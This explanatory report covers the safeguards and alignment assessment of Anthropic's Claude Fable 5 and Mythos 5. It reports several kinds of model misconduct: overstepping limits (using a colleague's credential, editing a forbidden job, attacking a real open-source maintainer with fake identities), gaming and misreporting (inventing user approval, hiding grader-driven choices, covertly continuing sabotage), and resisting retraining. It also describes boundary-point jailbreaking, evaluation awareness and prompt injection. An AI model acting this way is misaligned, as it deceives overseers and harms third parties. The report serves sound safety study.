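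The technical part of this argument is sound. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The attacker starts with a prompt, changes it slightly, checks whether the classifier still flags it, and repeats this until a version gets through. The attacker learns from every visible block that an attempt failed. With a hidden limit, the attacker would have to judge whether a long piece of code was slightly worse than it could have been, which is slow and unreliable.

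Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the hidden limit would stop a serious opponent. One expected Chinese developers to recognize the weakened answers within hours and treat them as refusals. Another replied that recognizing them would be hard for a developer who had never seen the full model do AI research. The second reader has a point, but detecting the limit would be at least as hard for honest users with fewer resources than a well-funded laboratory, such as graduate students.

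The essay's author was puzzled that Anthropic had not hidden its cyber safeguards too, if hiding made them stronger. One good reason not to hide them is that a defender who asks for a security review and gets a deliberately poor one may conclude that the software is safe, so an open refusal would do less harm. The same reasoning counts against hiding the limit on AI research, although a failed experiment is usually less serious than a hacked company.

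In Anthropic's favor, it disclosed the policy, and it could probably have weakened the model for a long time without anyone proving it. But the disclosure was in a 319-page system card, which few customers read, and the launch post's list of restricted subjects omitted this one.

Some prominent users were more interested in the model than in its restrictions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised its performance. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, called the release "super exciting" but found the safeguards too sensitive. Goldman does not quote either of them defending the secrecy.

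### The change to a visible fallback

On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologized and told reporters the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber and biology requests already did.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. It rewrote the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier version. It deleted the word "further" from another passage because the limit was no longer a different kind of safeguard from Fable 5's others. It kept the section on how the first version might have affected the model's welfare, but noted that this version was no longer in use.

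The revised description keeps the same three examples and the concern about other developers but drops the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic now wrote that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research, whereas the first version had promised this only for coding work. But a visible safeguard needs a wider margin, so making this one visible probably increased the number of harmless requests that trigger it. One reader of the LessWrong essay lost access to Fable 5 while asking it to correct the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 took over and did good work, so the reader noticed the switch only because a notice appeared.

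Anthropic also told Fortune that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up with the United States and its allies, which lead in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them. Claude might do so by optimizing adversaries' chips, for instance. This reason, which was not in the original passage, explains the inclusion of chip design better than a general worry about careless developers does. It doesn't explain why the limit also applies to American universities and start-ups, so Anthropic has to rely on its other reasons there.

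The reversal addressed the objections about trust and checking much better than the one about competition. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had lost. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!* takes a similar position, comparing the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rivals to its own applications. The comparison is loose because Fable 5 could do much of a rival's engineering, which Windows doesn't do. Anthropic described bans on building competing systems as standard in the industry, but the ban in its consumer terms is very broad. It covers competing products and gives as an example training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could apply to far more than frontier development.

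#### The model's own concerns

Anthropic also studied whether the hidden limit might harm the model, in case the model has welfare that matters. Early prototypes of the limit made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, and its output showed signs of distress. Anthropic then monitored for distress in the model's text and, using probes, in its internal activations. The launched version showed no more signs of distress than the model without the limit.

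The company also interviewed Claude models after giving them internal documents about the safeguard. Mythos 5 raised concerns about how Anthropic was developing it. Anthropic said it had resolved the central ones by the launch but did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether any resembled the objections researchers raised a day later. In later tests, Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback to the hidden limit but still expressed some concerns, which Anthropic does not expect to resolve fully.

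The interviews are weak evidence about what the model experiences, if it experiences anything. The reasoning failures are more concrete, and show that weakening a model as it works can disrupt it in ways the developer did not intend. This is a practical reason to hand the request to another model instead.

### The fear of a "permanent underclass"

The hidden limit added to a broader complaint that a few companies and their chosen partners would keep the best AI while everyone else got a restricted version. Before Fable 5 came out, people online were already calling those left behind a "permanent underclass." Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* reported that an anonymous X user wrote on the night of the launch that the underclass now had a start date of June 23. The post referred to the day Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription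 plans and start charging for it by use.

The argument is that a strong model makes its users more productive, so those who can pay for it earn more and can afford the next model too. People with less money use weaker models and fall further behind each time. Gizmodo connects this to resentment of Project Glasswing, which some saw as an early example of wealthy organizations getting the strongest models while the public got a "watered-down" one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* extends the argument to AI companies. If a model speeds up AI research and its developer withholds that help from others, the developer makes it harder for them to catch up.

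#### Access to the strongest model

For most people, the June release made access more equal. The public got a Mythos-class model about nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a fallback. The others fell back to Opus 4.8, which was still Anthropic's best public model until that day. In September and November, Anthropic released the public and restricted versions of each successor on the same day.

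But the restrictions fall heavily on a few professions. In August, Anthropic was still promising professional biologists vetted access that would bypass the block. By October, programs had opened to biologists and individual security professionals, which weakens the claim that only giant corporations can get the full model. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though, and a researcher without an institution may find it harder to prove a legitimate need. The system card's section on the AI development limit describes no similar route for people who build models.

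#### Price

Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so the worry about price had some basis. But the export control directive had taken both models offline by June 23, so nobody could use either one that day, contrary to what the X user expected. From July 20, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max plans ($100 or $200 a month) and its Team Premium plans, at 50% of their usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credited competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that few people would pay that much for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

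Subscribers on the $20 plan still had to buy usage credits, though they received a one-time $100 credit. A person who could afford $20 a month but not $100 therefore got a weaker model for everyday use. The reason was a shortage of computing power, which is less sinister than the underclass theory suggests. The model takes a lot of computing power to run, and one Reddit user compared unlimited access to giving every airline customer free flights on a private jet. Anthropic had promised at launch to restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity.

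The theory also assumes that people who start with a weaker model stay behind. So far, competition has kept bringing better models to the public. By November, people could use Fable 5.2, which scores well above the June model in dispute. The gap could still last, because people with more money could run more copies of each new model for longer.

#### AI companies and everyone else

The concern about AI research is stronger. Anthropic's staff can use its models for the research work that the public version refuses, and the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. If this help lets Anthropic develop each new model sooner, outsiders without it could fall further behind.

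The restriction has not kept OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, from competing. OpenAI can use its own models for research, and its GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 in November. Universities, nonprofit groups and small companies usually have no frontier model of their own, so a limit meant partly for foreign adversaries may affect them more. They can still use Opus 4.8, other companies' models or open-weight ones, and Anthropic has not published measurements of how much this slows their work.

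Access could also become less equal again. While Anthropic's November pause on general releases lasts, any stronger model the company finishes will be available to its staff before the public.

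## The alignment assessment

Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developer and users intend. A misaligned model might deceive its users, help with obvious misuse or work toward goals that nobody gave it. Fable 5's classifiers block dangerous requests from customers, but they do little to stop the model from causing harm during ordinary work. Anthropic therefore tested for misaligned behavior separately, mostly on Mythos 5 without the public version's extra safeguards.

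Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.8, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, and better aligned than its other earlier models. It saw very little harmful behavior that the model started on its own. The bigger problem was what Mythos 5 sometimes did to finish an assigned task. That problem occurred in a real software project less than seven weeks after the launch.

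### An audit of Claude by Claude

The main test was an automated audit with about 1,450 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In some, a simulated user tries to misuse the model. In others, the model has a chance to misbehave, and others are routine. Two investigator models each worked through the list, for about 2,900 sessions in total. One was a version of Opus 4.8 trained not to refuse, which is good at drawing out misuse. The other was Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic had found good at imitating ordinary users.

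The investigator plays the user and can invent the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else, or insert text as if the tested model had written it, which is called a prefill. In some sessions, Mythos 5 worked on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. Anthropic also started 86 scenarios from real internal sessions that offered unusually good opportunities to sabotage the company or its safety work.

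Mythos Preview scored every session from 1 to 10 on several dozen kinds of behavior. It scored sessions even on behaviors unrelated to their topic, such as political propaganda in a conversation about personal finance, so most averages are close to 1 for any model. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model misbehaves in real use.

Since Claude models did both the investigating and the judging, they may have missed faults they share. Petri, an open-source version of the audit with 173 scenarios, provided a partial check. AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs ran it, with judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos 5 roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure. But Petri is less realistic than Anthropic's own audit because it simulates all its users and tools.

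Mythos 5 was slightly more likely than Mythos Preview to cooperate with misuse and to accept unverified claims of permission. It was also more likely to report suspected wrongdoing without being asked, for instance by emailing a company's board or the US Securities and Exchange Commission about possible fraud. Anthropic advises customers not to give the model powerful tools in settings where it might come across what looks like serious institutional wrongdoing. In a smaller audit of about 440 misuse attempts with the classifiers on, Fable 5 was harder to misuse than Opus 4.8. More than half of those conversations fell back to Opus.

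Besides the audit, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, monitored most internal use of the model, and ran probes on its activations throughout most of the later stages of training. None of this revealed a consistent hidden goal. When the model did something wrong in training, its actions were at least roughly aimed at completing the task.

As an experiment, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the assessment and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos Preview wrote that it was, and that staff had expected some of the declines since earlier models as side effects of decisions that improved other things. The system card doesn't describe those decisions. Anthropic thought the review was slightly more favorable than the evidence supported. Mythos Preview is also an earlier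 Claude model, so it isn't really an independent reviewer.

### Reckless actions in pursuit of a goal

In one audit session, Mythos 5 had to open a pull request, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. The model found another employee's access credential. It noted that using it would put that person's name on the pull request, called this "ethically questionable", briefly reconsidered, and used the credential anyway.

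To compare models on this kind of behavior, Anthropic collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each session just before the destructive step and had several models continue from there for up to eight actions. Models are more likely to repeat their own mistakes than another model's, so Anthropic used sessions from different models and averaged the results.

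In a test that deliberately used situations where a model had already gone wrong, Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more people, for instance by changing a shared database instead of code on one machine. Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

The figures from monitoring internal use look much smaller. Anthropic found three kinds of problem, each in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model):

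- Mythos 5 got around a restriction to achieve some version of what the user wanted.
- It read its instructions as giving more permission than they did. One subagent edited a running job because its supervising agent had told it to, although both had noted that a person had forbidden this.
- It made up information that could matter for security. In one case, it invented a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, and then made the change.

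These rates are per completion, and a long job can involve hundreds of completions, so the risk per job is higher. If the model had a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction in each completion, the chance over a job of 100 completions would be about 1%. That happens to match Anthropic's separate review of 886 internal uses, in which the model worked around a block 1.0% of the time, but the two reviews used different criteria and 0.01% is an upper limit. The monitoring may also have missed some workarounds.

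In one odd case, a software fault put several Mythos 5 agents in the same workspace while they were solving math problems. They shut down each other's processes and tried to protect their own, sometimes by disguising them. Anthropic saw this once, and found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception in the monitored traffic.

The testing company Andon Labs saw similar reasoning in a business simulation, where Fable 5 ran vending machines in competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Under the instructions, only the most profitable agents could keep operating after a year. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It called this "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then went ahead, describing it as "market stabilization". Its rate of collusion was more than twice that of Opus 4.8, even after Andon Labs adjusted for Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails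 to other agents. It refused to commit insurance fraud, so it didn't treat the simulation as permission for everything.

### Fabrication that the model registers as false

Anthropic also compared what Mythos 5 wrote with what its activations suggested, mainly using a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. These descriptions can be wrong, and even an accurate one shows only that the model associates a concept with its situation, not that it acts on that concept.

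In one session, a user asked about an image, but the conversation contained only a placeholder. Mythos 5 described the image in detail and gave no sign that anything was missing. The descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly called the answer fabricated. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model sometimes knows it is making things up.

Simpler tests measured how often Mythos 5 makes things up when material or a tool is missing. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as a missing attachment. Mythos 5 invented the missing material in 18% of them, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Mythos Preview. On 500 prompts that asked for a tool the model didn't have, it invented results in 13%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.8 and 15% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic linked these results to the model attempting answers more often, which also helped it get more factual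 questions right.

Another test made it easy for the model to see data it wasn't supposed to use. Mythos 5 reported such leaks without prompting much more often than earlier Claude models. But even when explicitly instructed to report them, it failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Describing the use of leaked data as "cheating" made every Claude model less likely to mention it. When asked, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases, so asking directly at the end of a job is an easy precaution.

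The most disturbing descriptions came from a simulated session about retraining. Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent to being retrained and said it would not sabotage anything, but the autoencoder's descriptions of the same passage included "the adversary is the company/architects" and a reference to weighing sabotage. Anthropic warned that these ideas may have come from the conversation, which was about the model's autonomy. Nothing the model did in that session or elsewhere in the audits matched them. The descriptions are too little evidence to conclude that the model was hiding hostility, but they show why Anthropic doesn't rely only on what the model writes.

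### Reasoning that people can't follow

Anthropic monitors the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only if the reasoning is understandable. In the audit, Mythos 5's reasoning was clearly harder to read than that of Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 4.6.

Most of the difficulty came from dense shorthand and jargon. The worst examples appeared in a card puzzle during training, where the model began in ordinary English and ended with long strings of card symbols, arrows and skull emojis. It usually returned to normal language shortly before using a tool or answering a person.

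There is little sign that Mythos 5 wrote unreadable passages to conceal anything. In tests, Anthropic found that it was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. But a monitor can miss a problem in an unreadable passage whether or not the model meant to hide it.

Technical errors may also have made the model's reasoning less trustworthy, because they caused Anthropic's training process to grade that reasoning in a small fraction of episodes. Developers normally avoid this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out its bad intentions. When Anthropic published its August risk report, thezvi objected that the company had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", and also listed an incident in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run.

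### Unspoken thoughts about graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, which can be another AI model, sets its reward. The model may then learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what the user wants. Anthropic looked for "grader awareness", meaning signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. It studied a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, so the details may not apply fully to the released model.

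For each coding transcript, Anthropic took activations from 50 random tokens of the model's output and used the autoencoder to describe them. Most of the grader awareness this revealed was passive, in that the model only registered that a grader existed. Sometimes the model appeared to choose its actions to satisfy the grader, almost always in training environments that Anthropic already considered easy to exploit. Grader awareness increased during training, and the model's written output almost never mentioned it.

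In one example, the model was working as a coding agent and found the finished solution to its task in the project's history. Nothing prohibited looking at it. The model copied a choice from the solution, justified that choice as good engineering and did not mention the source in its report. The autoencoder's output described reasoning that had to look like good practice rather than "matching the grader".

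Anthropic then suppressed the activation patterns linked to grader awareness. The model drew less attention to its own good conduct, said less often that it had followed instructions, and flagged fewer small decisions as judgment calls. Its reward also fell, so thinking about the grader had helped it score, mainly by changing how it presented its work. Anthropic found little grader awareness in real internal use and no serious misbehavior resulting from it. But it did not test whether strengthening the patterns would lead the model to exploit its tasks.

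### AISI's tests of research sabotage

AISI focused on the risk that a model working as a research agent inside an AI company might sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had described methods for this kind of testing in April. AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5, using newer methods to make the scenarios realistic.

In one test, AISI gave the model ordinary research work and watched for sabotage. Mythos 5 never compromised the research. In the other test, AISI added a prefilled record in which the model appeared to have already begun compromising the research, and checked whether it would continue. The table gives the main results, in percent.

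| Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively continued a compromise already begun | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| When it continued, reasoning and output didn't match | 69 | 68 | 0 | 15 |
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 7.2 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| Told real deployment data from a synthetic copy | 84 | 72 | 78 | 60 |

The second row covers only cases where the prefilled record included reasoning. A mismatch means the model acted covertly, because its output didn't reflect its reasoning. If those cases are typical, Mythos 5 covertly continued the sabotage in about 10% of all trials (14% × 69%), compared with about 1.4% for Mythos Preview. The other models continued so rarely that their mismatch rates may be based on very few cases.

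Anthropic did not consider the 14% result actively dangerous, since the model hadn't written the sabotage it was continuing and might never encounter such a record in real use. AISI was uncertain but gave reasons to take the result seriously. A model could drift into misconduct in small steps, or a misaligned copy could pass its work to an aligned one, which might then continue it. Agents often continue each other's work, so the second possibility seems plausible. Mythos 5 was also more helpful than the other models when the research was legitimate, so it may simply be more inclined to continue any work it is given.

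### What evaluation awareness does to a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In one audit scenario, Mythos 5 discovered that a pharmacy was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered how it should behave in the evaluation. It decided to alert someone rather than intervene. That was a reasonable response, but the test can't show whether the model would have done the same in a real pharmacy.

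Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects that 80% of the scenarios in an audit are tests, misbehavior would show up in only 0.2 × 10% = 2% of them. The rate in real use could be as high as 10%, five times the audit's figure.

AISI's results show that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be able to recognize a test. Partly because the scenarios were more realistic, Mythos 5 never mentioned a test during the ordinary research work and did so only 1.3% of the time in the continuation test. But when AISI asked it to tell real deployment data from a synthetic copy, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked, all the models could also tell AISI's sabotage tests from real use, probably in part because the stakes were higher than in ordinary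 work.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes, with the autoencoder, and by asking the model afterward how likely the session was to be a test. All three measures were high in the audit, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Awareness was lowest in scenarios built from real Claude Code sessions. The probe results for those scenarios were similar to those for genuine use, but the autoencoder results and the model's own ratings still differed between the two.

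Besides using realistic scenarios, Anthropic tried to correct for evaluation awareness by suppressing activation patterns associated with it in 200 scenarios, many of which had made the model suspicious before. Of the three patterns it used, the one with the clearest effect was derived from descriptions of agents who behave differently when watched. With this pattern suppressed, Mythos 5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. It was more likely to accept doubtful claims of authority and to bypass steps that needed approval. In many of the sessions with the largest changes, the model still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

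Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of a test may do more to help the model act on a concern than to help it notice one. If so, the model may act on its concerns less often in real use, where nothing reminds it that someone may be checking. But suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, sometimes changed the misbehavior score by a comparable amount, so some of the increase may come from the interference itself. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and attempts at self-preservation stayed rare throughout, so the experiment gave no sign that suspicion of a test was hiding these behaviors.

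A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had Mythos Preview check 2,440 transcripts from such tests for sandbagging and other problems. Only nine scored high enough for a researcher to review.

Anthropic thought it unlikely that evaluation awareness had seriously undermined its conclusions. Its best argument was that Mythos Preview had behaved in real use much as the tests predicted, and Mythos 5 seemed similar. That argument is reasonable for common behavior, but a few months of limited use can't reveal much about rare, high-stakes situations. Some of those might look so strange that the model would suspect a test even when they were real.

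### The "very low" verdict

Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The executive summary originally said "low", and Anthropic corrected it on June 25 to match the detailed section.

The verdict relied heavily on the earlier assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable, had similar alignment and was no better at evading safeguards, so it could not have added much risk. Releasing Fable 5 did raise two new risks, that the model might undermine research at another major AI developer or that it might influence decisions inside a government. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had no consistent goals that would lead it to do either. The company admitted that it could see far less of what happens at other organizations than of its internal use, and it counted monitoring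 outside the company as only a weak protection.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", although it considered "very low" still defensible. The essay *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, on the forum LessWrong, describes this as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk in the 186-page report, along with automated research and chemical or biological weapons.

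Anthropic supports the rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably catch most of what remains. The claim about unknown misalignment depends partly on the alignment tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

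The August report assessed the company's models as of July 15, so it did not cover what Mythos 5 did ten days later.

### The July attack on a real software project

From July 25 to 28, AISI tested several models on cybersecurity challenges, with their cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports 122 attempts and 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at what turned out to be real people and organizations. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the actions occurred in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Without the number of runs per model, these counts don't give each model's rate.

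In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It also created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The maintainer refused. AISI knew of no resulting harm but called the episode "a serious security incident" (quoted in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). AISI then searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior and began adding real-time monitoring to its tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also stressed that the test conditions did not reflect commercial use.

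Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames failures of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. The June audit had also found both in Mythos 5, when the model used a colleague's credential after admitting that doing so was questionable.

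The same post covers three other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

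Those four cases show a different problem with evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, but it may also do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. To test whether this explained the July attack, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI reported in October, in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", that the model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

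This resembles the June experiment in which the model noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. It suggests that teaching the model to recognize harm won't be enough, because it often does so already.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether its successors improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. AISI found that the newer models said more often that they were in a test. Until someone can separate the two explanations, the lower attack rate is weak evidence of better alignment.

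The "very low" verdict was about severe outcomes, so the incident doesn't refute it. Mythos 5 was working on an assigned task with its safeguards off, and it failed. But the incident weakens the distinction Anthropic drew in June between harm the model starts on its own and recklessness in pursuit of a user's goal. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a maintainer, and having an assigned goal did not stop it from attacking a stranger. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment of the incident.

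### METR's October review

METR gave an outside opinion on the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

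That reasoning makes the low risk rating much less durable than Anthropic's reasoning would. Limited capability offers less protection with every new release, while a more capable model with the same good alignment may still be fairly safe.

METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for the June assessment too, because Anthropic relied on monitoring for some of its most reassuring figures, including the rates below 0.01%.

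The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while it reviewed their text. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

METR had much more access for its second review, published in November, which covered a different danger. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If research is speeding up that much, the capability limits that METR found reassuring in October may not last long.

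## Conduct with users, hostile instructions and model welfare

Fable 5's extra classifiers cover a few technical subjects. On most others, including violence, drugs, suicide and elections, the response depends mainly on the model's training and the developer's instructions. Anthropic tested these responses with both harmful prompts and sensitive but harmless ones, in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy.

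Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API with no added instructions, and again with the system prompt from its Claude app. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The Mythos models are not in the app. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely, API | Same, app | Harmless prompts refused, API | Same, app |
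|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09 | – | 0.03 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Mythos Preview | 95.86 | – | 0.01 | – |

A language model bases its reply on all the text it receives, so a system prompt can change the reply without changing the weights. Anthropic publishes the app's system prompt, which includes strict rules on child safety. Before the launch, Anthropic also added a rule against giving information about doses and combinations of illegal drugs, which the model tended to provide when the user seemed likely to take the drugs anyway.

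The app's prompt cut Fable 5's unsafe responses by about half, from 3.1% of harmful prompts to 1.5%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. The classifiers made no measurable difference, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored within the margin of error of each other.

### Where the model helped too much

Anthropic's policy experts found that Mythos 5 was good at judging a conversation as a whole. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a fake grassroots campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to.

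It did worse when a request had a plausible innocent purpose. When asked for the warning signs of grooming, it recognized that an abuser could misuse the answer, but still gave examples of the language groomers use, with only caveats added. In another test, it noted that voter outreach scripts written to look like the work of local residents could be deceptive, but wrote them anyway. The alignment tests found the same pattern of noticing a problem and going ahead. The app's system prompt reduced both problems.

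Fable 5 responded correctly to every harmful single-turn prompt about child safety. In longer conversations on the subject, it responded appropriately 88% of the time through the API and 96% in the app, about the same as Opus 4.8. In a few cases, the summary of the model's reasoning contained sensitive text that the model had correctly left out of its answer. A developer who shows these summaries to users could therefore reveal what the model withheld.

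As a coding agent with the classifiers off, Mythos 5 refused 90% of malicious hacking requests and helped with 99.6% of permitted ones. Opus 4.8's rates were both about 95%. Mythos 5 also refused 86% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. It sometimes agreed to compile information about individuals, which the public version's new classifiers are not designed to catch.

### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

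The clearest regression was in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the tests, a Claude model played the user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's experts had written. A conversation passed only if every reply from the tested model was appropriate.

| Model | Appropriate, API | Appropriate, app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | – |
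| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

Fable 5 handled 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm safely through the API, so its failures came mainly in longer conversations. A conversation could fail without the model encouraging suicide. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5 was more likely than Mythos Preview to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and research has not shown that they reduce the urge to self-harm. Mythos 5 was also more likely to tell users they had a condition they hadn't mentioned, such as depression. Both models sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, but Mythos 5 was better at responding to hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change.

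An error margin of 14 points is about what a sample of 50 conversations would produce, assuming it is a 95% interval. Fable 5 scored 12 points below Mythos Preview, but the margin on that difference is about 19 points (√(14² + 13²)), so the scores alone can't show that the model got worse. The experts' reading of the transcripts does support that conclusion. The 38-point gap between the API and the app is far too large to be chance.

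This matters most to developers building on the API, because they don't get the app's system prompt automatically. A company that makes a companion or tutoring app could release something much less safe than Claude's own app without realizing it. Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards. They can adapt the published prompt but would need to test their version, since the 96% figure applies only to Anthropic's own setup.

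For eating disorders, the app's prompt directs users to a working helpline, but the model on the API may still recommend one that has closed. The model also sometimes introduced calorie counts or body mass figures while trying to convince users that their eating was disordered.

Anthropic runs these tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Little had changed on that measure by September, when Anthropic reported 60% for Fable 5.1 through the API and 94% in the app. Anthropic was still relying on instructions to correct behavior it had hoped to fix in training.

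### Political and social bias

To test political bias, Anthropic gave the model 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing points of view and compared the quality of the answers. Fable 5 was about as even-handed as Opus 4.8. It refused more often than other recent models, mostly when asked for a one-sided essay or its own political opinion. The refusals were roughly balanced between political sides.

Mythos 5 also showed little social bias on a standard set of questions about traits such as race, age and disability. When a question didn't give enough information to choose a person, the model correctly declined to choose 99.9% of the time. When the question did give enough information, the model was right 84.5% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were failures to choose anyone. It wrongly chose the stereotyped person in 51 of almost 30,000 cases, compared with 17 for Mythos Preview.

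Fable 5 responded safely to 298 of 300 harmful election prompts (99.33%) through the API and made no mistakes in the app.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, a file or an email. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize their inbox, and one email might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward private messages to the attacker. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the messages without contacting the agent directly, and the same email could work on thousands of inboxes.

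Agents that use a web browser are especially exposed to attacks. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain one, and that the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

#### Why a fixed benchmark is weak evidence

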